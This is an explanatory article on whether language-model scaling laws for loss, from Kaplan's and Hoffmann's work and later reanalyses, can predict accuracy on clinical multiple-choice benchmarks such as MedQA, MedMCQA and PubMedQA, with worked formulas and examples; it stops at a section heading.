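# Do language-model scaling laws predict accuracy on specialised tasks such as clinical question answering?

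## What is being scaled, and how is clinical question answering scored?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until the true continuations get high probabilities. As the model, its training text and the computation used to train it grow, its average prediction error falls along a regular curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Because large training runs are expensive, developers fit scaling laws to small models to estimate a large model's error before paying to train it.

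These scaling laws predict a language model's error at guessing text. People who want to use a model in medicine usually look instead at the share of medical exam questions it answers correctly.

### Loss, size and compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Their vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens.

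Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. Model size (N) is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training data (D) is the number of tokens of text the model learns from. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that the training takes. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, so C is about 6 × N × D. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs roughly 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

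The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss on the whole text is the average of these values. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its losses on them are 0.69 and 2.30, and its average loss is 1.50. A lower loss is better. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way.

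Scaling laws for the loss are usually power laws. In the basic form that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the loss equals a floor plus a term that shrinks as scale grows:

L = L∞ + a / C^α

Here L∞ is the floor, a is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. N or D can replace C. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log a − α log C, so plotting L − L∞ against C on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, gives a straight line with slope −α. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same proportion of the remaining loss above the floor.

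That proportion tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curves without a floor, found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss would take a model about nine thousand times larger. The slope can also differ between ranges of scale, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical description rather than a theorem.

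Kaplan's group, and later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), fitted their scaling laws to the loss from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models tested on medical exams have usually had further training. Some are trained to follow instructions. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, tested both PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, a version of it trained in this way. Other models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Current models do this without prompting, as Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large*.

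Further training can change a model's test score substantially without making the model larger. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave the same exam to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model further trained on other question-answering tasks. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The two models also differed in design and pre-training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of further training, but it shows that a model with more parameters (a higher N) does not always score higher.

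### The clinical tests

Most of the standard tests are multiple-choice exams. Here is an invented question in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE):

> A 61-year-old man comes to the emergency department with swelling of the lips and tongue. He has no rash and no itching. Two weeks ago he began taking lisinopril for high blood pressure. Which substance most likely caused the swelling? (A) Histamine (B) Bradykinin (C) Aldosterone (D) Angiotensin II

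The answer is B. To work this out, a candidate has to recognise the swelling as a side effect of the drug and then recall that drugs of this class slow the breakdown of bradykinin, neither of which is stated in the question.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a set of questions from real and mock medical exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part, MedQA-USMLE, has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. The compilers randomly deleted one wrong option from each English question, which left four options. In a sample of 100 English questions, 98 described a patient and 2 asked for a single piece of knowledge. The compilers also assembled 18 medical textbooks, and two doctors judged that the books held enough evidence to answer 88 questions in another sample of 100.

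The questions in MedMCQA are much shorter, about 13 tokens on average against 117 in MedQA-USMLE. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) took them from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock papers for those exams. In this format, the bradykinin question would omit the patient and read something like "Lisinopril causes swelling of the lips by raising the level of which substance?" Of the 193,155 questions, only the 6,150 in the test set come from the official papers of one of the two exams, and their answers are not public. Researchers therefore often report results on the 4,183 development questions or on some part of them (Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000), so two published MedMCQA scores may rest on different questions.

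MMLU, the benchmark on which GPT-3 and UnifiedQA were tested, covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Medical researchers use only some of them. Singhal and colleagues chose six: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Together these have 1,089 test questions, though a single MMLU subject may have as few as 100. The professional medicine questions are USMLE practice questions, so they are similar in kind to those in MedQA.

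*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) differs in giving the model a text to read. Its questions are the titles of biomedical papers, for example whether a certain drug reduces a certain complication after surgery. The model receives the title and the paper's abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. In a sample of 200 questions, 96.5% required reasoning about the numbers in the abstract.

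Singhal and colleagues call this a closed-domain task, since the answer follows from a supplied text. MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU are open-domain, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training unless it is connected to a search tool. The distinction depends on how researchers run a test as much as on the questions. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on systems that look up medical literature, uses a version of PubMedQA without the abstracts, so the same 500 questions test whether a system can find the evidence. Other closed-domain tests supply patient records. One of these, LongHealth, uses long records and was among the easiest of the 30 tests that *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran on 61 models.

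The hardest multiple-choice test in that suite was MedXpertQA. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (*MedXpertQA*, 2025) built it because leading models had begun to score above 95% on the older exams. They started with 37,543 questions from licensing exams, 17 American specialty board exams and other sources. They removed any question that at least one of a group of weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts, and used records of human answers to remove questions that people found easy. They then used language models to reword the remaining questions, so that models were less likely to have been trained on them, and to add wrong options until each text question had ten options. Licensed doctors checked the result. Scores on MedXpertQA are low partly because its questions were filtered to be hard for the models of the time. In the *Medmarks* runs, the average model scored 78% on MedQA, 66% on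 MedMCQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA.

| Test | Source of the questions | Test questions | Options | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | US licensing exams and mock exams | 1,273 | 4 | Work from a patient's case to a diagnosis, treatment or mechanism |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 6,150 (4,183 in the development set) | 4 | Mostly recall facts from 21 medical subjects |
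| MMLU, six medical subjects | Practice exams and course questions | 1,089 | 4 | Recall and apply biology and medicine |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research papers | 500 | 3 (yes, no, maybe) | Read an abstract and infer its conclusion |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | Licensing and specialty board exams, filtered for difficulty | 2,450 | 10 | Reason about specialist cases |

### From answers to a score

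The score on each of these tests is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Computing it requires a rule for what counts as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next token. This method is closely related to the loss, because both depend on next-token probabilities. Models that reason in writing produce a whole passage instead, and a grading program has to find the choice in it. Warner and colleagues noticed in early runs that models lost marks for correct answers in an unexpected format, so they wrote a more tolerant grader. Small models and medically trained ones ignored the formatting instructions more often than others, so a grader that accepts only the expected format can distort the comparisons between sizes and kinds of model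 that a study of scaling needs.

Raw accuracy also includes lucky guesses. Someone who picks at random gets 25% on a four-option test and 10% on a ten-option one, so 40% is a better result on the second than on the first. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, correct for this with the formula

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

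where Q is the accuracy and Q_random is the accuracy of random guessing. The chance-corrected accuracy Q′ is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 40% becomes 0.20 with four options and 0.33 with ten. For anyone fitting a curve the correction is more than cosmetic: a formula that lets accuracy fall to zero for very small models cannot describe a multiple-choice test, where accuracy levels off at the guessing rate.

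Krajewski and colleagues estimated Q_random by training ten tiny models, each with less than 10^17 FLOPs, and averaging their scores, rather than assuming one over the number of options. The choice of baseline matters on PubMedQA. Random guessing among its three answers gives 33%, but always answering "yes" gives 55.2% on the labelled questions. An accuracy of 60% normalises to 0.40 with the first baseline and only 0.11 with the second.

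Then there is luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions that the examiners could have asked. What matters is the accuracy on the whole pool, and the test only estimates it. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of the estimate is

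√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a model that scores 90% on the 1,273 questions of MedQA-USMLE, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,273) = 0.0084, or 0.84 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 88.4% to 91.6%. For one that scores 69% on a single MMLU subject with 100 questions, it is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points, and the interval runs from about 60% to 78%. A forecast that misses the second score by eight points could still be right about the model's underlying ability.

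Chance correction stretches these errors along with the scores. On a four-option test it divides both by 0.75, so 0.84 points become 1.12.

The interval for the 100-question subject is probably still too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this type suit tests with thousands of questions but usually understate the uncertainty, often badly, when there are fewer than a few hundred. Error bars can also be too narrow when a test asks several questions about one document, because the answers are not independent. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one general reading test. Comparisons between models are more reliable. Two models tested on the same exam tend to fail on the same hard questions, so much of the luck cancels out if the analyst compares their results question by question.

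A loss and an exam score are thus computed from very different amounts and kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on 660 million held-out tokens of web text. A MedQA score is based on 1,273 four-option questions, and the 18 textbooks that cover most of the knowledge they require contain under 13 million tokens. A scaling law predicts the loss from N, D or C. Can a law fitted to loss also predict the score on such a test?

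## What did Kaplan and Hoffmann design their laws to predict?

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups both fitted their laws to the loss and did not try to predict test scores. They wanted to know how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. Their answers disagreed, and the researchers who later looked for the reason have tested the laws more rigorously than either group did.

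### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. They kept only links with a minimum score from other users, as a rough sign that people found the page worth reading. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embedding parameters (a table with a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary), because the trends were cleaner without them. They measured performance by the loss on held-out documents, averaged over passages of 1,024 tokens.

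They then let one quantity at a time limit the model and fitted a power law to each:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of training text, the formula for parameter count, N, gives a loss of 2.30. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 3% if the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. The large constants in the formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. Models of the same size but very different depth and width had losses within a few percent of each other, so N alone can represent a model's design.

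A second formula covers the case where size and data both run short:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

N_c and D_c are constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data. When D is very large, the second term approaches zero and the formula reduces to the law for N, and it likewise reduces to the law for D when N is very large. The formula can also be used to estimate how much text a larger model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much data.

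A developer with a fixed compute budget rarely trains a model until it stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token than small ones do. Training a large model briefly, and stopping while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach, was therefore a more efficient use of compute than training a small model until it stopped improving. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fits, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

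They also recognised that their laws could not hold indefinitely. If data grows this slowly, the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the scales could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Kaplan and colleagues also took models trained only on WebText2 and measured their loss on two collections of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web. The loss was higher on these texts than on WebText2, but it fell as the models grew, and the gap stayed roughly constant. For a given loss on WebText2, how long a model had trained made no difference to its loss on the other texts. None of these collections was specifically medical, but if the pattern extends to medicine, a model that gets better at predicting web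 pages should also get better at predicting medical textbooks.

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, but Kaplan and colleagues left open "whether continued improvement on the loss translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They compared the loss to the total output of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which technologies are behind the growth.

### Hoffmann's equal split

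Developers followed the advice to build bigger models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind asked whether this was a good use of compute. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

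In one method, the group trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then used the training curves to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size and the best amount of training text both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

Another method fixed the compute budget in advance. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, the group trained models of various sizes, giving smaller models more text so that every run used the same compute. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget formed a valley, with models on the left too small and models on the right trained on too little text. The group fitted a parabola to each valley to find the model size with the lowest loss. This method gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data.

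The remaining method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Unlike Kaplan's formula, this one simply adds the two extra losses.

The best split follows from the formula by calculus. Since C = 6ND, a fixed budget means D = C / (6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

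L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls when the model grows by a small percentage, and the right side measures the same for data. At the best split, then, 1% more parameters and 1% more text are worth equally much. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt ∝ C^(β / (α + β)) and D_opt ∝ C^(α / (α + β))

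If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5 and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale. The group fitted similar values, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data.

The difference from Kaplan's advice grows as compute increases. With a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for model size makes the model 155 times larger and the training text 6.5 times longer. An equal split multiplies both by 32.

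Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, against about one for Gopher. The appendix to their paper gives the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so anyone can work out the losses that the formula predicts for the two models:

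Gopher: 1.69 + 406.4 / (2.8 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7 / (3 × 10^11)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 ≈ 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Gopher's shortage of data adds almost five times as much to its loss as its shortage of parameters. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.03, and its additional training data lowers it by 0.09. The net reduction is a little under 0.06, or about 3% of the loss. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.6% to 14.4%.

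### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model's parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan's group used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all of its runs, and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. At that point the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann's group also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Because the best achievable loss follows a slightly curved line, a trend fitted to very small models has a somewhat different slope from one fitted to larger models.

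Hoffmann's group compared its newer law with Kaplan's at a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, for which Kaplan's law called for 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's for 2.86 billion. The group trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. Hoffmann's recommendation was therefore better at that budget, but the comparison doesn't show why Kaplan's law recommended too large a model.

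Porian, Wortsman and colleagues rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and changed one thing at a time in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for model size after each change.

| Change, added to those above it | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
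|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's setup) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's group first obtained 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to account for its choice of batch size. The largest step comes from how the group counted compute. It left out the last layer, which converts a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in a large model but about 90% in the smallest models. The warm-up mattered because it lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run, and the smallest models should have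 finished training before it ended.

Hoffmann's explanation accounts for little of the gap. Matching the schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and in the last row Porian and colleagues reached about 0.5 without lowering the learning rate. A badly matched schedule raises the loss but hardly changes the best split of compute between model size and training data.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They started from Hoffmann's formula, removed the embedding parameters from the count, and restricted the models to Kaplan's range of sizes. This gave an exponent for model size between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

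Their fitted relation between the two ways of counting shows how this happens. A model with 1,000 parameters by Kaplan's count has about 476,000 in total, nearly all in the embedding table. A model with 10 million by Kaplan's count has about 20 million in total, so the true size grows 42-fold while the counted size grows 10,000-fold. If the training text also grows 42-fold, as an equal split requires, counted compute grows about 425,000-fold. Since 10,000 is roughly 425,000^0.71, a researcher who uses Kaplan's count finds an exponent of 0.71 instead of the true 0.5. Pearce and Song checked the argument by training five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. They found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

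Pearce and Song also explained why the loss seems to fall much more slowly with compute in Kaplan's paper than in Hoffmann's. Kaplan's exponent, before the batch-size correction, was 0.057, while Hoffmann's formula implies 0.155 to 0.178. Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss, whereas Hoffmann's describes only the part above the floor, which shrinks faster in percentage terms. When Pearce and Song fitted a law without a floor to losses simulated from Hoffmann's formula, again using Kaplan's range of model sizes and way of counting, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

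Together, the two reconciliations support Hoffmann's split. They also show that forecasts from small models can easily go wrong. Choices that hardly matter in a large model, such as whether to count the last layer, changed the recommended size of a large model severalfold.

### How well the formula has held up

The research organisation Epoch AI found a problem in Hoffmann's paper too. The constants in the appendix imply using about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with the paper's other two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of points in one of the paper's figures, then fitted the formula again.

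They traced the mismatch to two errors. Hoffmann's group had rounded the constants, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, which one of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors has since confirmed. The early stop explains why the paper gave a confidence interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. An interval that narrow would have required around 600,000 training runs.

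The new fit has a higher floor (1.817) and a larger β (0.366). It gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three of Hoffmann's methods now agree. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla change as well:

| Constants | Gopher | Chinchilla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.993 | 1.937 | 0.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.967 | 1.921 | 0.05 |
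| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.974 | 0.03 |

Chinchilla comes out ahead each time, but the new fit predicts less than half the advantage that the printed constants give. The new constants are also inexact, because the recovered losses are only accurate to about 0.01. Any attempt to convert the predicted difference in loss into a difference in test scores therefore starts with considerable uncertainty.

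The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes listed in Hoffmann's paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes calculated from the models' listed dimensions. They repeated the fit separately with the listed sizes, with sizes from the standard formula, and with sizes from an adjusted formula that reproduces most of the listed ones. The best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

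They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant across compute budgets, and random errors mostly made the estimates less certain. Adding the same number of parameters to every model was more serious, because it made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the embedding table is roughly this kind of error, since it removes a large share of a small model's parameters but almost none of a large model's.

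The parabolas that Hoffmann's group fitted to its loss valleys are slightly the wrong shape. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this biases the estimated split even when the data contain no noise. For the published data behind Llama 3, a Meta model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the paper estimates the resulting waste at about $1.4 million. Fitting the full formula largely avoids this bias.

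The formula itself is least accurate when size and data are far out of balance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested it on two large grids of training runs and found small errors in the middle of each grid and errors of several percent in the corners. The cause, they argue, is that Hoffmann's formula adds the two shortages as if they had nothing to do with each other. In the measured losses, extra data helps more when the model is also larger. Their remedy combines the two older formulas:

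L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Any other value makes the effect of data depend on model size, as in Kaplan's formula. The average error for runs well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other.

The corners matter because developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the models smaller and cheaper to run. A law fitted only to balanced runs predicts these models poorly. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) measures this using R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions. When the formulas were fitted to runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, the average R² at other ratios was 0.78 for Hoffmann's and 0.50 for Kaplan's.

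The general rule that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate has held up best, along with a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter at the scales Hoffmann's group studied. The best ratio is less certain at larger scales. For runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not exclude any ratio from 4 to 40. Videau and colleagues found that their formula and Hoffmann's, fitted to the same runs, give optimal ratios that differ a hundredfold at the largest budgets.

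### Where accuracy came in

These fits, corrections and disputes all concern the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues measured accuracy only after they had completed the law, to check whether Chinchilla was the better model.

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared Chinchilla and Gopher on text prediction. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of The Pile, a public collection of varied text. The improvement was about 3% on abstracts of medical research papers, close to what the printed constants predict for text in general. But it ranged from just under 3% on mathematics problems to 16% on older books, so the gains were less uniform than Kaplan's constant offset might suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues warned against reading too much into these numbers, because Chinchilla's training data was four times as large as Gopher's and may have included some of the test passages.

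Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on question-answering tests such as MMLU, a 57-subject exam, because they thought leakage of test data into the training set was less of a concern there. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the MMLU questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla scored higher in 51 subjects, lower in four and the same in two, including medical genetics.

This is good evidence that the better split produced a more capable model, but much weaker evidence about how accuracy depends on loss. The formula predicted that Chinchilla would have the lower loss, but the paper did not predict a gain of 7.6 points or which subjects would improve. Two models also give only two points, which curves of many shapes could fit, and the group listed the lack of other large runs as a limitation. Even this one comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also used a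 different optimiser, a slightly different vocabulary and a somewhat different mixture of text. The new optimiser alone lowered the loss in the group's smaller experiments.

Porian and colleagues note that compute-optimal scaling, as they, Kaplan and Hoffmann define it, concerns only the pre-training loss. They call predicting a model's abilities from small experiments an important open problem. Other researchers have since fitted laws to accuracy itself. To predict a medical exam score from Kaplan's or Hoffmann's law, a forecaster also needs a relationship between loss and accuracy, which neither paper supplies.

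## Why can loss fall smoothly while accuracy does not rise smoothly?

Loss depends on the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, while accuracy counts each exam answer as right or wrong. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation from loss to accuracy and measured where the relationship with training compute weakens.

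### From a probability to a mark

The calculation starts from the model's loss on the few tokens of one correct answer, not from the average loss that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws predict. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next:

p(correct) = exp(−loss on the correct answer)

A multiple-choice test allows only the listed options, so the scoring program ignores all other text and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1:

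share(correct) = p(correct) / (sum of p over the listed options)

The program then picks the option with the largest share. The mark is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The group applied this to five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Compute varies within each family because its models either differ in size or are copies of one model saved at different points in training. The tests included PubMedQA and the six medical subjects of MMLU. For every question, the group calculated the rank correlation between compute and score across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always came with a higher score, and 0 means that the two had no consistent relationship.

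On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of p(correct). Using p(correct) itself made no difference, because it leaves the models in the same order. Rescaling p(correct) to the listed options cut the proportion to about 40%, and marking the answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found similar patterns on their other tests. The scores' correlations fell in this order in at least 82% to 90% of the combinations of test, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

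Marking answers as right or wrong unavoidably weakens the relationship with compute somewhat. A mark has only two values, so even a question that changes once from wrong to right, and stays right, cannot follow compute perfectly. But the drop from 90% to 40% happens before marking, when the wrong options enter the calculation. If a wrong option gains probability faster than the correct one, the correct answer's share falls even though its own probability has risen.

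Whether an answer is marked correct also often depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. With four options, the correct answer is always chosen if its probability is above 0.5 and never chosen if it is below 0.25. Between those values, it is chosen only if no wrong option has a higher probability. For example, a correct answer with a probability of 0.4 is chosen if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has the whole 0.6.

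### One question at three model sizes

Take the invented question about the man whose lips and tongue swell after he starts lisinopril. The correct answer is bradykinin. Histamine is a tempting mistake, because it causes the swelling in allergic reactions. Suppose that three models, each ten times larger than the one before, give the options these probabilities:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
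| Bradykinin (correct) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Histamine | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Aldosterone | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Angiotensin II | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 4.61 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Share of the correct answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss on the correct answer falls by 1.61 each time, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The share rises by 0.05 and then by 0.25, while the mark stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. The medium model has learned that the answer is probably a substance involved in swelling, which makes both bradykinin and histamine more probable. Only the large model has learned enough to distinguish between them.

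The marks of the two smaller models show no progress. The loss on the correct answer does, but it doesn't show when the mark will change. For example, another medium-sized model might also give bradykinin a probability of 0.05 but give histamine only 0.04, and it would get the question right with the same loss.

The probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew, but for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. To forecast accuracy from these probabilities, an analyst would need a separate curve for every wrong option of every question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues left open whether anyone can fit such curves and extend them to larger models. They also studied only tests where the answer is taken from the options' probabilities. When a model writes out its reasoning before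 answering, that adds another step between loss and accuracy.

### From single questions to an S-shaped curve

A test contains many questions, and they don't all change from wrong to right at the same scale. A common fact may need little compute and a rare one much more. If F is the fraction of answerable questions that have already changed at training compute C, then a simple model of the test score is

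accuracy = g + (u − g) × F(log C)

Here g is the accuracy of guessing and u is the highest accuracy a model can reach, which is below 100% if some questions have a wrong answer key or more than one defensible answer.

Suppose that g is 25% and u is 95%. Suppose also that the changing points form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^22 FLOPs, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten. The score then follows an S-shaped curve:

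| Training compute (FLOPs) | Questions changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| 10^20 | 2.3% | 26.6% |
| 10^21 | 15.9% | 36.1% |
| 10^22 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 10^23 | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| 10^24 | 97.7% | 93.4% |

A tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 points of accuracy near the floor, 24 in the middle and less than 10 near the ceiling. Accuracy rises more steeply when the questions require similar amounts of compute. If the standard deviation of the compute required were a factor of two instead of ten, accuracy would go from 25% at 10^21 FLOPs to 95% at 10^23, and a researcher with few models in that range would see a sudden jump.

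The accuracy floor equals the guessing rate only if a weak model's preferences are unrelated to the answer key. On MMLU, for example, each letter is correct about equally often, so a model that always answers A scores about 25%. The floor can be lower on a test with very tempting wrong options, or on one like MedXpertQA, which leaves out questions that weaker models answered reliably. Larger models can also get questions wrong that smaller ones got right, which makes the accuracy curve less regular.

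An S-shaped curve is still smooth, so an analyst may be able to fit one to the scores of several models, but deriving it from the average loss is harder. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out that changes in the probabilities of the wrong options do not simply cancel out over many questions. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another leaves their total unchanged, but it can change whether the model's answer is marked correct if either option was close to overtaking the correct one.

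### Rare medical facts in an average loss

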